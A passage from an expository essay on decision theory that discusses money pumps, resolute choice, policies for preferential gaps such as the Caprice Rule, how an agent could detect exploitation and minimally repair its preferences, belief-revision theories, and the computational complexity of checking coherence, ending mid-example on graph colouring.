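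The counter-preferential version is the most direct. Its defenders say that the agent does better by following through on its plan than it would have done without one. Gustafsson answers that this reason no longer applies by the time of the last offer. The agent is then choosing between keeping A and switching to C, and it prefers C. The fee it might have paid earlier is irrelevant to that choice.

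One way to resist his answer is to judge a whole series of choices instead of each choice separately. Chrisoula Andreou does this in her 2023 book *Choosing Well*, using Warren Quinn's example of a "self-torturer", who can keep turning up a device that causes him pain and receives more money at each setting. He always prefers the next setting to the current one, but he prefers the first setting, with no pain and no money, to the last, where he is rich and in agony. Andreou argues that people also put outcomes into categories such as "good" and "terrible". On her view, a rational series of choices must not end in one category if the agent could have reached a better one.

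Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, agrees about judging the whole series but argues that a rule based on preferences alone can stop the losses, without the categories. Option X "covers" option Y if the agent prefers X to Y and to everything that Y beats. The Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids the agent to end up with a covered option. In the Upfront Money Pump, A covers A minus the fee, so the agent must end up with A, B or C.

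The agent has to apply this rule to every option that was available at the start. If it considers only the options still open, it can plan to stop at B in the three-option cycle, but once it holds B, the rule lets it pay for A. By then it can no longer keep A without paying, so the rule doesn't exclude A minus the fee.

An agent that looks ahead to avoid bad outcomes can still be exploited if it follows its preferences at every later choice. Gustafsson gives such an agent a ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. Suppose a trader offers to make the ticket final for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait for the draw and then charge $2 to exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B. The agent's preferences are strong enough that it would accept any of these exchanges, which would leave it with the same chances as before but $2 poorer. So it pays the $1. It could have kept the original ticket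 for free by refusing both offers, but only if it was prepared to turn down an exchange it wanted.

Thoma accepts this consequence but points out that anyone choosing directly from A, B and C must also pass up an option they prefer to the one they take. She also argues that preferences are fallible summaries of more basic attitudes, such as wanting money and wanting to avoid pain, so an agent can override a preference without overriding what it cares about. This weakens Gustafsson's objection, which assumes that an agent's preferences already capture everything it cares about. But it also supports repair, because an agent that knows a preference is mistaken would seem to do better by correcting it than by repeatedly overriding it.

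Resolute choice also makes planning harder. Backward induction works only if the best choice at each stage doesn't depend on options that are no longer available. A resolute agent's choices can depend on them, so it can't rely on this method. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes versions that prevent money pumps and are practical to compute.

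### Two pumps for a preferential gap

Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between an apple (A) and an orange (B). Let A+ be the apple plus 10 cents, and A− the apple minus 10 cents. The agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but also has a gap between B and each of A+ and A−. Two simple pumps are designed to exploit these gaps, and the agent starts with A in both.

In the first, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, the trader makes two offers:

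1. The trader offers B for A. The agent doesn't prefer either, so it may accept.
2. If it accepts, the trader offers A− for B. Again the agent doesn't prefer either, so it may accept.

An agent that accepts both offers ends up with A−, though it could have kept A.

The second is a single-sweetening pump, which changes only the final offer:

1. The trader offers B for A. The agent may refuse.
2. If it accepts, the trader offers A+ for B.

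An agent that refuses the first offer loses no money, but it misses a sure gain because it ends up with A when it could have had A+. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes this failing from being exploited. An agent is "unexploitable" if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose.

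Neither pump forces the agent to do anything. In the first, it might stop at the orange, and the trader would simply have swapped an orange for an apple. Gustafsson also thinks that a cautious agent would refuse the first offer, because accepting could lead to A− and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A. His Precaution Money Pump turns this caution against the agent. It again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the game:

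1. Keep the apple for a fee of 10 cents.
2. Keep the apple for a fee of 20 cents.
3. Exchange the apple for the orange.
4. Exchange the apple for the orange, less 10 cents.

Suppose the gap is wide enough that none of these fees settles the choice between the fruits. The agent might then accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third offer would therefore risk getting the orange less 10 cents, with no chance of anything it prefers to the orange, so it would take the orange. At the second offer, it might choose either the apple less 20 cents or the orange. Refusing the first offer would therefore risk getting the apple less 20 cents, with no chance of anything it prefers to the apple less 10 cents, so it accepts and pays 10 cents for an apple it already had.

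This is a much better argument for completeness than the simpler pump, because a cautious agent has to pay. But it assumes that an agent with a gap between two options ignores which one it already holds and what it has turned down. An agent with a policy for handling gaps can take both into account.

### Three policies for handling gaps

The simplest policy is to trade only for something you prefer to what you have. John Wentworth describes it in *Why Subagents?* (2019), where he compares an agent whose preferences have gaps to a committee whose members must all agree to any change. In the fruit example, both members could like money, but one could prefer every apple option to the orange while the other preferred the orange to every apple option. One or the other would then veto any swap between fruits. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, if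 the number of options is finite.

Economists use the term "status quo maintenance" for the habit of keeping what one has. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, notes that Michael Mandler used incomplete preferences to explain it in 2004. In these pumps, it leads to the same choices as Wentworth's rule. The agent keeps A throughout the souring pump and refuses all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump, without needing to look ahead. But it also keeps A in the sweetening pump, where it could have had A+.

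Elliott Thornley's Caprice Rule deals with both problems. One half, which he proposed in *There are no coherence theorems*, forbids an agent to settle for something worse than an option it has turned down. The agent may exchange the apple for the orange, but must then refuse A−, because it gave up A. The other half forbids the agent to settle for something worse than an option it will be able to get. In the sweetening pump, the agent can see that A+ will be available, so it must not end with A. It therefore accepts the orange, which it may then keep or exchange for A+. The rule is named for the agent's freedom to choose however it likes among the options the rule allows.

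| Policy | Souring pump | Sweetening pump | Memory needed | Foresight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | May end with A− | May end with A | None | None |
| Trade only for something preferred | Keeps A | Keeps A, misses A+ | What it holds now | None |
| Status quo maintenance | Keeps A | Keeps A, misses A+ | What it holds now | None |
| Caprice Rule, backward half only | Ends with A or B | May end with A | Options turned down | None |
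| Full Caprice Rule | Ends with A or B | Ends with A+ or B | Options turned down | Offers still to come |

The record needn't be long, because the agent can delete any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option. But the agent still needs the record, because if it forgets the apple after taking the orange, it may accept A−.

None of these policies fully solves the problem of cyclic preferences. Under Wentworth's rule, the agent goes round the whole cycle, because it prefers each option to the one before. The backward half of the Caprice Rule stops the agent at C, by which point it has lost $1. The full rule fails if the agent can see that A, B and C are all available, since each is worse than one of the others.

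Petersen formalized the Caprice Rule as Dynamic Strong Maximality and proved that it works for agents without such cycles. The rule requires a plan to pass two tests. First, the plan must survive a comparison with the plans available now. This comparison eliminates any plan that is worse than another, and then any plan that the agent considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Second, no other surviving plan may have been preferable to it at an earlier stage.

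When the agent knows every offer in advance, it never ends up with a plan worse than another available one. This also holds if chance events intervene, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent applies the rule by reasoning backward from the last choice, that condition isn't needed. An agent that has no cycles in its preferences and never looks ahead can still miss gains, but no series of known trades can force it into a sure loss.

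The second test only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it disprefers. Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice therefore doesn't apply. He could still say, as he does of the conservative version, that abandoning the plan isn't irrational, because an apple the agent has already given up need not affect its choice between an orange and A−. That may be true, but following the policy isn't irrational either, and it prevents the loss.

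### How much must the agent foresee?

Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires an agent to know which trades it will be offered, which real agents rarely know. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose an agent that takes the orange has a 50% chance of then being offered A+, and would accept with probability *p*. Taking the orange gives it a 0.5*p* chance of ending up with A+ and otherwise leaves it with the orange. If it doesn't prefer this lottery to the apple, it can keep the apple without making a dominated choice.

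A commenter thought that this let the agent off too easily. If it takes the orange and then accepts A+ whenever it can, it ends up either with A+, which is better than the apple, or with the orange, which is no worse. Surely it should prefer a plan that is sometimes better and never worse? Thornley replied that this principle would itself create a cycle. Write B+ and B− for the orange with 10 cents more or less, and suppose that the gap between the fruits survives these changes too. The agent would then have to prefer:

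- B to an even chance of B− or A+, since B is better than B− and no worse than A+.
- That even chance to A, since A+ is better than A and B− is no worse.
- A to an even chance of A− or B+.
- That second even chance to B, which completes the cycle.

This reply is strong because, for an agent with gaps in its preferences, "no worse" doesn't mean "at least as good", so a principle that treats the two as equivalent can't be right.

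But gaps cause another difficulty with lotteries. Lederman imagines a consumer with no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. The consumer doesn't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to staying put, nor gaining four oranges and losing two apples. A coin toss between these trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would definitely like. Lederman still finds it plausible that the consumer should not accept the toss, and proves that under fairly natural assumptions this answer conflicts with the independence axiom. Accepting the toss isn't a money pump, because it doesn't lead to a sure loss. But an agent that trades only for what it prefers could take the toss and end up with a bundle it would have refused if offered directly.

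### A market that turns down certain gains

Wentworth wanted his rule to describe financial markets. In *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a market is very hard to exploit but can't in general be described by a single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

He discussed this with Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who wrote up a stylised version of their conversation. In one example, Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, and the market price of a mushroom is three peppers. Someone offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, she accepts, but if Bob does, he refuses. Prices are the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the prices can't predict whether the offer will be accepted.

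Wentworth argued that such a market avoids money pumps but passes up certain gains. Suppose it is offered two trades:

- Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms.
- Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second, though together the trades would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob no worse off. Soares agreed that a system can be immune to money pumps without having a utility function. But he said competent traders would accept both trades and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

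Wentworth pointed out that this requires side deals at prices other than the market price. Soares replied that people who want the goods will find a way to make such deals, or can agree on a policy in advance. For example, if Alice and Bob know that one of them, chosen at random, will be offered $1 million at a cost of $1 to the other, both gain in expectation by agreeing that whoever gets the offer will accept it. Wentworth was partly persuaded, but said that many real systems, including the organs of the body, don't make side deals. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps.

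Wentworth later withdrew his original claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

| Topping | John Wentworth | David Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can reach pepperoni only through anchovy, they stay with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. This has the same structure as the sweetening pump, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+.

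They can do better by signing a contract in which each gives up his veto. If one change comes up more often than the other, the contract could be a bad deal for one of them, so they let chance decide whether each promise is binding. They choose the probabilities so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is to replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to fill them in.

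Thornley objects that this result follows from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the preferences. A committee that followed the Caprice Rule would accept anchovy in order to reach pepperoni, and wouldn't need a contract. The argument also works only if the agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it signs the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this, and suggest that the argument could describe a designer who chooses a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

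Even then, filling the gap doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A over B with probability *p*. It is equally likely to face a pump in which B leads to A+, so that choosing A is a mistake, or one in which A leads to B+, so that choosing B is a mistake. Its chance of a mistake is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever the value of *p*. The designer can improve on this only if one pump is more likely than the other. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right about some short-sighted agents, but an agent that foresees the offers can keep its gaps and still collect the gains.

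### Has the agent changed its preferences or only its policy?

An agent that refuses a trade seems to face a dilemma. Either it still prefers what it refuses and is acting against its own preferences, as in the counter-preferential version of resolute choice, or its preferences have changed, as in the revision version. The dilemma is awkward for an agent with cyclic preferences, which faces it when it keeps A and refuses C.

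An agent with gaps isn't overriding anything, but Wentworth suspected the Caprice Rule gradually completes its preferences. For instance, after the agent trades its apple for an orange, it will always refuse A−, as if it now preferred the orange. Thornley agreed the rule could have this effect over time, but said it might take very long or never finish.

Petersen rejects the suggestion where the agent knows what offers it may face, because an agent can make a choice that its preferences don't require. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Likewise, an agent offered A, A+ and B may take B today and A+ when offered the same choice again, which it wouldn't do if it had come to prefer B.

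You can't always tell the difference from a single history of trades. Thornley gave the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+, an improved version of B. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would have accepted B+. But a commenter pointed out that an agent that wanted A all along could have made the same trades as an indirect way of ending up with A.

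The reply that only the policy has changed is therefore convincing for gaps, and it also matters in practice for cycles. An agent that removes its cycle by reversing its preference for C over A will refuse to trade A for C from then on. A resolute agent refuses that trade only when it is part of a losing series, and can still accept it as a separate deal. It keeps more of its original preferences, but it must be able to tell which offers belong together, and a trader has an incentive to make them look unrelated.

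## How would an agent detect that it is being exploited and repair its preferences?

An agent can detect a money pump by checking its records for a series of trades that returned it to an earlier holding with less money. It can then drop, reverse or weaken one of the preferences that led to those trades. Detecting the pump is fairly simple, but choosing which preference to change is harder, and most rules for choosing come from theories about how to correct inconsistent beliefs.

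### Detecting a loop

The agent needs a ledger and a map of its preferences. The ledger lists every option the agent has held since its last repair and how much it had paid by the time it got each one. The map has an arrow for each preference, pointing from the option the agent would give up to the one it would pay for. In the three-option cycle, the arrows run from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A.

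The agent can set its alarm to go off at any of these points:

- After a trade that has returned it to an earlier holding at a loss.
- Before a trade that would do so.
- Before any trade that would complete a loop on the map, even if it hasn't yet made the other trades. When a trader offers C for A, the agent looks for a chain of arrows from C back to A, and finds one through B.

An agent will sometimes detect exploitation where there is none. Grace's traveller, who pays to fly to Paris and back, ends up where they started with less money, but has lost nothing by their own standards. Choices also vary by chance. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently, even when their tastes haven't changed.

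The wording of an offer can also matter. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% picked the full clean-up. When they asked another 170 people for a figure that would make the two programmes equally good, only 12% of the answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. An agent with preferences like these could have arrows in both directions between the same two options. It should therefore record how the trader worded each offer, and it may want to see a loop twice before changing anything.

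### Repairing the three-option cycle

Suppose the agent would pay up to $5 to exchange B for A, up to $3 to exchange C for B, and up to $1 to exchange A for C. A trader charges the agent $1 for each swap and takes it from A to C to B and back to A. The agent reads its ledger back to the last time it held A and finds that all three preferences contributed to the loop. The weakest is the $1 preference for C over A, so the agent deletes it.

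If it now holds A, it refuses to pay for C. If it holds C, it pays for B, then for A, and then stops. The result doesn't depend on which option it started with, as it would under the crude rule of reversing the preference behind the last swap.

The deletion leaves a preferential gap between A and C, which a trader could still exploit. If the agent accepts free swaps across the gap, a trader can give it C for A, then charge $1 to swap C for B and $1 to swap B for A, leaving it $2 poorer each time round. The agent can prevent this by trading only for something it prefers. But if it then holds C, it will refuse to swap directly to A for $1, though it would pay $2 to get there through B. It can avoid this waste by inferring a preference for A over C from the two preferences it still has. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that infer a preference only if it holds in every acceptable ranking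 that fits the known preferences. Here the only ranking that fits is A, B, C.

Reversing the preference for C over A gives that ranking directly. Weakening it is less reliable. If the agent lowers the most it will pay to trade A for C from $1 to 50 cents, it will refuse a trader who charges $1 but not one who charges 40 cents.

To remove the loop by weakening its preferences, the agent has to make their strengths consistent. The three strengths add up to $9, the most a trader could charge for each trip round the loop. If the agent takes $3 off each of the three, it prefers A to B by $2, is indifferent between B and C, and prefers A to C by $2. It could instead change only the comparison between A and C, from preferring C by $1 to preferring A by $8. Both repairs change the strengths by $9 in total.

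The timing of the alarm matters less than one might expect:

| When the alarm sounds | What the agent does | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first swap | Deletes C over A and keeps A | Nothing |
| Before the third swap | Deletes C over A, then buys A because it still prefers A to B | $3 |
| After the third swap | Deletes C over A and keeps A | $3 |

An alarm before the third swap would not save the agent any money here, because the agent already holds B and would still buy A back under its repaired preferences. If its preference for A over B had been the weakest, the agent would have deleted that preference instead and kept B, which would then be its favourite option and would have cost it $2 to reach.

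The Upfront Money Pump requires a fuller record. In this pump, the agent pays a fee to keep A and never swaps it. The alarm still sounds because the ledger shows the agent holding A before and after, with less money, but the ledger contains no trades from which to trace the faulty preferences. The agent must also have recorded that it paid because it expected to take B later to avoid ending up with C.

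### What counts as a minimal change?

Deleting the weakest preference applies the more general principle that a repair should give up as little as possible. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives three reasons for this principle. Changing preferences takes effort, existing preferences preserve the results of past reasoning that the agent may have forgotten, and long-term plans depend on fairly stable preferences. The principle is widely accepted, but researchers disagree about how to measure the size of a change.

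The best-known account is the AGM model of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. To stop believing a claim, an agent considers the largest parts of its belief set that don't imply the claim, selects the best of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected parts share. To accept a new claim, it first gives up any belief that the claim is false. The model expresses minimal change through a condition called Recovery, which requires that if the agent gives up a belief and later restores it, everything lost with it comes back.

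The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives a counterexample to Recovery. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

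A more basic problem with using AGM for reactive repair is that it assumes an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent agents have the same belief set, containing every possible claim, and it can't be used to identify which of an agent's original beliefs caused the contradiction.

In Sven Ove Hansson's work on belief bases, a belief base lists only the beliefs an agent holds independently, without everything they imply, so a contradiction in one place leaves the rest of the list intact. To repair a contradiction, the agent finds each "kernel", a set of beliefs that produces the contradiction only when all of them are present, and removes at least one belief from each. If transitivity is a fixed background rule, a loop of preferences is a kernel. The change is minimal in the sense that the agent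 removes only beliefs that helped produce the contradiction.

This condition allows the agent to delete any of the three preferences in the cycle, so it needs another rule to decide which one. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. For example, a scientist would normally abandon a single observation before a law of nature. In the worked repair, the dollar strengths serve as the entrenchment ranking.

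Agents may not have such a tidy ranking. Doyle (1991) argues in *Rational Belief Revision* that in practice the preferences guiding a repair are partial and sometimes conflict. One might favour keeping strong preferences and another keeping old ones. He proves that no method of combining such partial preferences satisfies all of a set of rationality conditions, much as no voting system satisfies every reasonable requirement. An agent's rules for repair could therefore be inconsistent in the same way as the preferences it is trying to fix.

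Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979 store each belief with the reasons for it. When a contradiction appears, the program traces the reasons back to the assumptions behind them, withdraws one, and removes every belief that has lost its support. An agent that recorded the reasons for its preferences could do the same. If it preferred C to A only because it thought C was rarer, it could withdraw that assumption along with every preference that depended on it.

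In 1995, Hansson extended the AGM approach from belief revision to preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic*, he thought priorities like entrenchment were unsuitable for preferences, because an agent can accommodate a new preference by moving either of the options involved in its ranking. He proposed keeping the revised preferences as similar as possible to the old ones.

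Grüne-Yanoff gives the example of a diner who ranks Afghan food (A) above Bangladeshi (B) and Bangladeshi above Chinese (C), and then comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. The new ranking could be B, C, A; C, A, B; or C, B, A. Hansson's measure, which counts reversed pairs, rules out the last because it reverses all three pairs, while the others reverse only two. But if the diner instead gives each option a number and adds up how far the numbers move, all three rankings can be equally close to the original. Grüne-Yanoff prefers counting pairs, though he accepts that a good reason can override the count. For instance, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, the diner may have reason to move both below the Chinese one.

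In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner choose between the remaining rankings by strength. In their example, a streaming service assumes a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then reports liking the comedy more than the arthouse film. The service keeps the new preference and adds back the old ones from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would complete a loop.

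Deleting a preference may not remove it, because it may follow from others. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, imagine that Alice prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges, apples to oranges, and all three to bananas. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them to apples. If she deletes only her preference for apples over bananas, it still follows from her preferences for apples over pears and pears over bananas, and likewise through oranges. She also has to delete either her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, or her preferences for apples over pears and oranges. The smallest repair always deletes the original preference plus one more for each option ranked between the two being compared.

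These accounts would treat the three-option cycle differently:

| Account | Meaning of minimal change | Result for the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| AGM | Restoring a belief brings back everything lost with it | Can't locate the conflict |
| Belief bases | Nothing goes unless it contributed to the conflict | Any of the three preferences may go |
| Entrenchment | The least valuable beliefs go first | C over A goes |
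| Truth maintenance | One assumption goes, with whatever depended on it | Depends on the recorded reasons |
| Hansson's preference revision | As few pairs as possible change | B, C, A or C, A, B, if C over A must stay |
| Alechina and colleagues | The fewest preferences go | A over B or B over C goes, if C over A must stay |
| Haret and Wallner | The strongest preferences stay | C, A, B, if C over A must stay |

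The last three accounts keep C over A because they treat it as new information that the agent has to accept. This suits a streaming service whose user has just corrected it, but not a money pump, which exposes a conflict among preferences the agent already had. Hansson's semi-revision is a better model for a money pump. In semi-revision, a new claim survives only if it has more value than the old ones it contradicts. C over A is worth $1 and the preferences it contradicts are worth $3 and $5, so the agent would drop C over A.

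### A limit on the losses

An agent that chooses among *n* options and repairs itself by deleting preferences can lose only a limited amount if it never pays more than a fee *f* for a trade and repairs each loop as soon as it returns to an earlier holding.

1. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of options, and the agent has at most one preference for each pair.
2. Every repair deletes at least one preference and none comes back, so there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 repairs.
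3. After *n* trades, the agent has held *n* + 1 things in a row. There are only *n* options, so it must have held one of them twice. It therefore makes at most *n* paid trades before each repair.
4. Its total losses are at most *n* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *f*, or *f* *n*²(*n* − 1)/2.

With $1 trades, the limit is $9 for three options, $450 for ten and $495,000 for a hundred. Actual losses will usually be much smaller. The last loop contains at least three preferences and the repair deletes only one, so at least two always survive. This lowers the maximum number of repairs by two. With three options, that leaves one repair and a maximum loss of $3, as in the example. After its last repair, the agent may still pay for up to *n* − 1 more trades, but each one gets it something it prefers.

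Inferred preferences don't affect the limit if the agent treats them as the theory of belief bases recommends. It should mark A over C as inferred from A over B and B over C, and withdraw it if it drops either of those. Any loop that includes an inferred preference can then be traced back to a loop of original ones, so each repair still deletes an original preference.

An eleventh option adds ten pairs and raises the limit on the agent's losses from $450 to $605, and a trader who can keep inventing options can keep raising it. If the agent's tastes keep changing, its losses have no limit. For example, if its preference for C over A returned every month, a trader could take $3 from it every month.

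Repairs that reverse preferences can also go on forever. For example, an agent with the three-option cycle might also prefer C to a fourth option, D, and D to A, each by $2. A trader first collects $3 by trading with the agent around the original loop. The agent then reverses its weakest preference, so that it now prefers A to C by $1. This creates a new loop, in which it prefers A to C, C to D and D to A. The trader sells it D, then C, then A, and collects another $3. The weakest preference is again the one between A and C, so the agent reverses it again. This restores its original preferences, and the trader can start over.

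An agent that deletes preferences escapes after two repairs. It loses $3 on the original loop and deletes C over A, then loses $4 going from A through D, C and B, and deletes one of the $2 preferences. It could have broken both loops at once by deleting B over C, but it hadn't yet discovered the second loop when it made the first repair. (Later sections discuss how the order of repairs affects the outcome and how much computation a repair takes.)

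### Many traders who each take a little

As Schick suggested, an agent that notices the pattern after a couple of losing trades can stop dealing with that trader. But a group of traders could split the trades among themselves over several years. One gives the agent C in exchange for A, another gives it B for C, and a third gives it A for B, and each trade seems ordinary.

This would defeat an agent that kept a separate account for each trader, but not one that kept a single ledger. The loop is in the agent's own holdings, and the limit on its losses doesn't depend on how many people it trades with or how long they take. The ledger also stays short, because it needs at most one entry for each option held since the last repair.

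The objection is stronger if the agent ignores small losses to avoid false alarms. Suppose it repairs its preferences only when its losses to any one trader reach $20. A hundred traders could then take almost $2,000 without triggering a repair. If it instead adds up its losses from completed loops across all traders, it will pay at most $20 plus *n* × *f* before each repair, or $23 with three options and a $1 fee.

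The agent also needs a single record of all its bets. In the 60/60 example, it could buy its two tickets from different bookmakers, and neither ticket guarantees a loss by itself. The agent will find the conflict only if it adds up the payoffs from all its bets.

A group of traders can still exploit the agent by disguising what they sell. If the agent doesn't recognise A when they offer it again, it records A in the ledger as a new option and the alarm doesn't go off.

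### Why should the preference for money win?

Another objection is that the wish not to lose money is only one of the conflicting preferences. An agent that has paid $3 to trade around the loop could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and decide that it doesn't mind the payment and so doesn't count it as a loss.

If the agent doesn't take transitivity for granted, the three preferences conflict only when combined with its preference for having more money. By the standard of belief bases, the agent could remove any one of these four preferences. Entrenchment is a reason to keep the preference for money, because that preference affects every purchase the agent makes. An agent that stopped caring about money would pay any price for anything, and preference strengths of $5, $3 and $1 would be meaningless.

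That reason is weaker if the agent becomes indifferent only to the money it spends on this loop. This change is small and doesn't affect its other purchases, at least until it runs out of money for them. A designer can prevent the change with what Makinson called screened revision, in which certain core beliefs are immune to change. The preference for money would be protected, so the agent would have to resolve every loop by changing something else.

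This is a sensible precaution for a program that manages someone's savings, but it doesn't show that the alternative is irrational. It also means reactive repair can't leave every question about the agent's values until a conflict arises, because the designer has to decide in advance what counts as a loss.

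## Is full coherence too hard to compute, and is local repair any easier?

Checking a large set of beliefs for full coherence, or finding the smallest repair, can take an impractical amount of computation. Checking a few beliefs at a time, or looking for a loop of preferences, is much faster. But some kinds of local repair are as hard as global repair. An agent can also be fully coherent with fairly little computation if its designer doesn't mind which coherent beliefs or preferences it ends up with.

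Computer scientists judge how hard a task is by how fast the number of steps it takes grows with the size of the problem. A task takes polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. A task is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows of a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard task. An NP-complete task is an NP-hard task whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. These labels describe the worst case, so particular examples may be easy.

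| Task | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check probabilities for coherence, with every possible outcome listed | Polynomial time |
| Check probabilities for coherence, with only the claims listed | NP-complete |
| Check every set of at most *k* claims, for a fixed *k* | Polynomial time |
| Find a loop in a list of preferences | Time proportional to the length of the list |
| Find the fewest preferences to drop | NP-hard |
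| Work out what follows from a minimal revision of logical beliefs | Thought to be harder than any NP-complete task |

### Arbitrage profit

An agent's arbitrage profit is the largest sum per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee against its stated probabilities. Suppose the agent gives probability *p*ᵢ to claim *i*. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if claim *i* is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. A bettor who puts a stake of *b*ᵢ on the claim pays *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and receives *b*ᵢ if it is true. A negative stake means selling the bet to the agent. Then:

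The arbitrage profit is the maximum over stakes *b* of the minimum over outcomes *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where |*b*₁| + … + |*b*ₙ| ≤ 1.

In the 60/60 example, the bettor's best plan is to sell the agent half a unit of each ticket. The bettor collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather, so the arbitrage profit is 0.1. This is half the 20 cents of the original example because the total stake is now $1, while the original two $1 tickets had a total stake of $2.

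The profit also equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, if distance means the largest change to any single probability. The nearest coherent assignment to 60/60 is 50/50, which changes each figure by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove the general result in four steps:

1. The bettor's guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome. This is also the lowest expected profit under any probability distribution over the outcomes, because an average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it.
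2. The problem is therefore a contest between the bettor, who picks the stakes, and an opponent, who picks the distribution. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who moves first.
3. If the opponent moves first, its distribution gives each claim a coherent probability *q*ᵢ, and the bettor expects to make *b*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) on claim *i*. The best plan is to put the whole stake on the claim with the largest gap between *q*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ, which earns exactly that gap.
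4. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance to the nearest coherent assignment.

Finding the best stakes is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of claims and outcomes. The solution gives both the stakes a bettor needs for exploitation and a coherent assignment for repair, which changes no probability by more than the arbitrage profit.

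### Why a long list of claims is hard to check

The program is fast only if someone has listed the outcomes, and the list can be enormous. Ten unrelated yes-or-no claims have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and fifty have about a quadrillion. Andrews and Sarkar tested forecasts of a stock's daily return, which they divided into four ranges. Four days of returns have 256 possible outcomes, and thirty days would have more than a quintillion.

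Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, asked whether a cleverer method could avoid the list. They start with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which A has probability 0.8, B has 0.3 and "if A, then B" has 0.6. The last claim counts as false only when A is true and B is false. The chance of that is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so "if A, then B" can have a probability of at most 0.5, not 0.6. They proved that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete in general. It is NP-hard because, when every claim has a probability of 1, it becomes the well-known NP-hard problem of deciding whether all the claims can be true together. But a coherent answer is easy to check, because *m* claims never need more than *m* + 1 outcomes with a probability above zero.

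The problem stays NP-complete even if each claim combines at most two simple statements. The proof uses the problem of colouring a network with three colours, which works like scheduling exams over three days when some pairs of exams share students. Suppose an agent thinks each exam is equally likely to be on any of the three days. It is also certain that no exam will be on two days and that no two exams with shared students will be on the same day.

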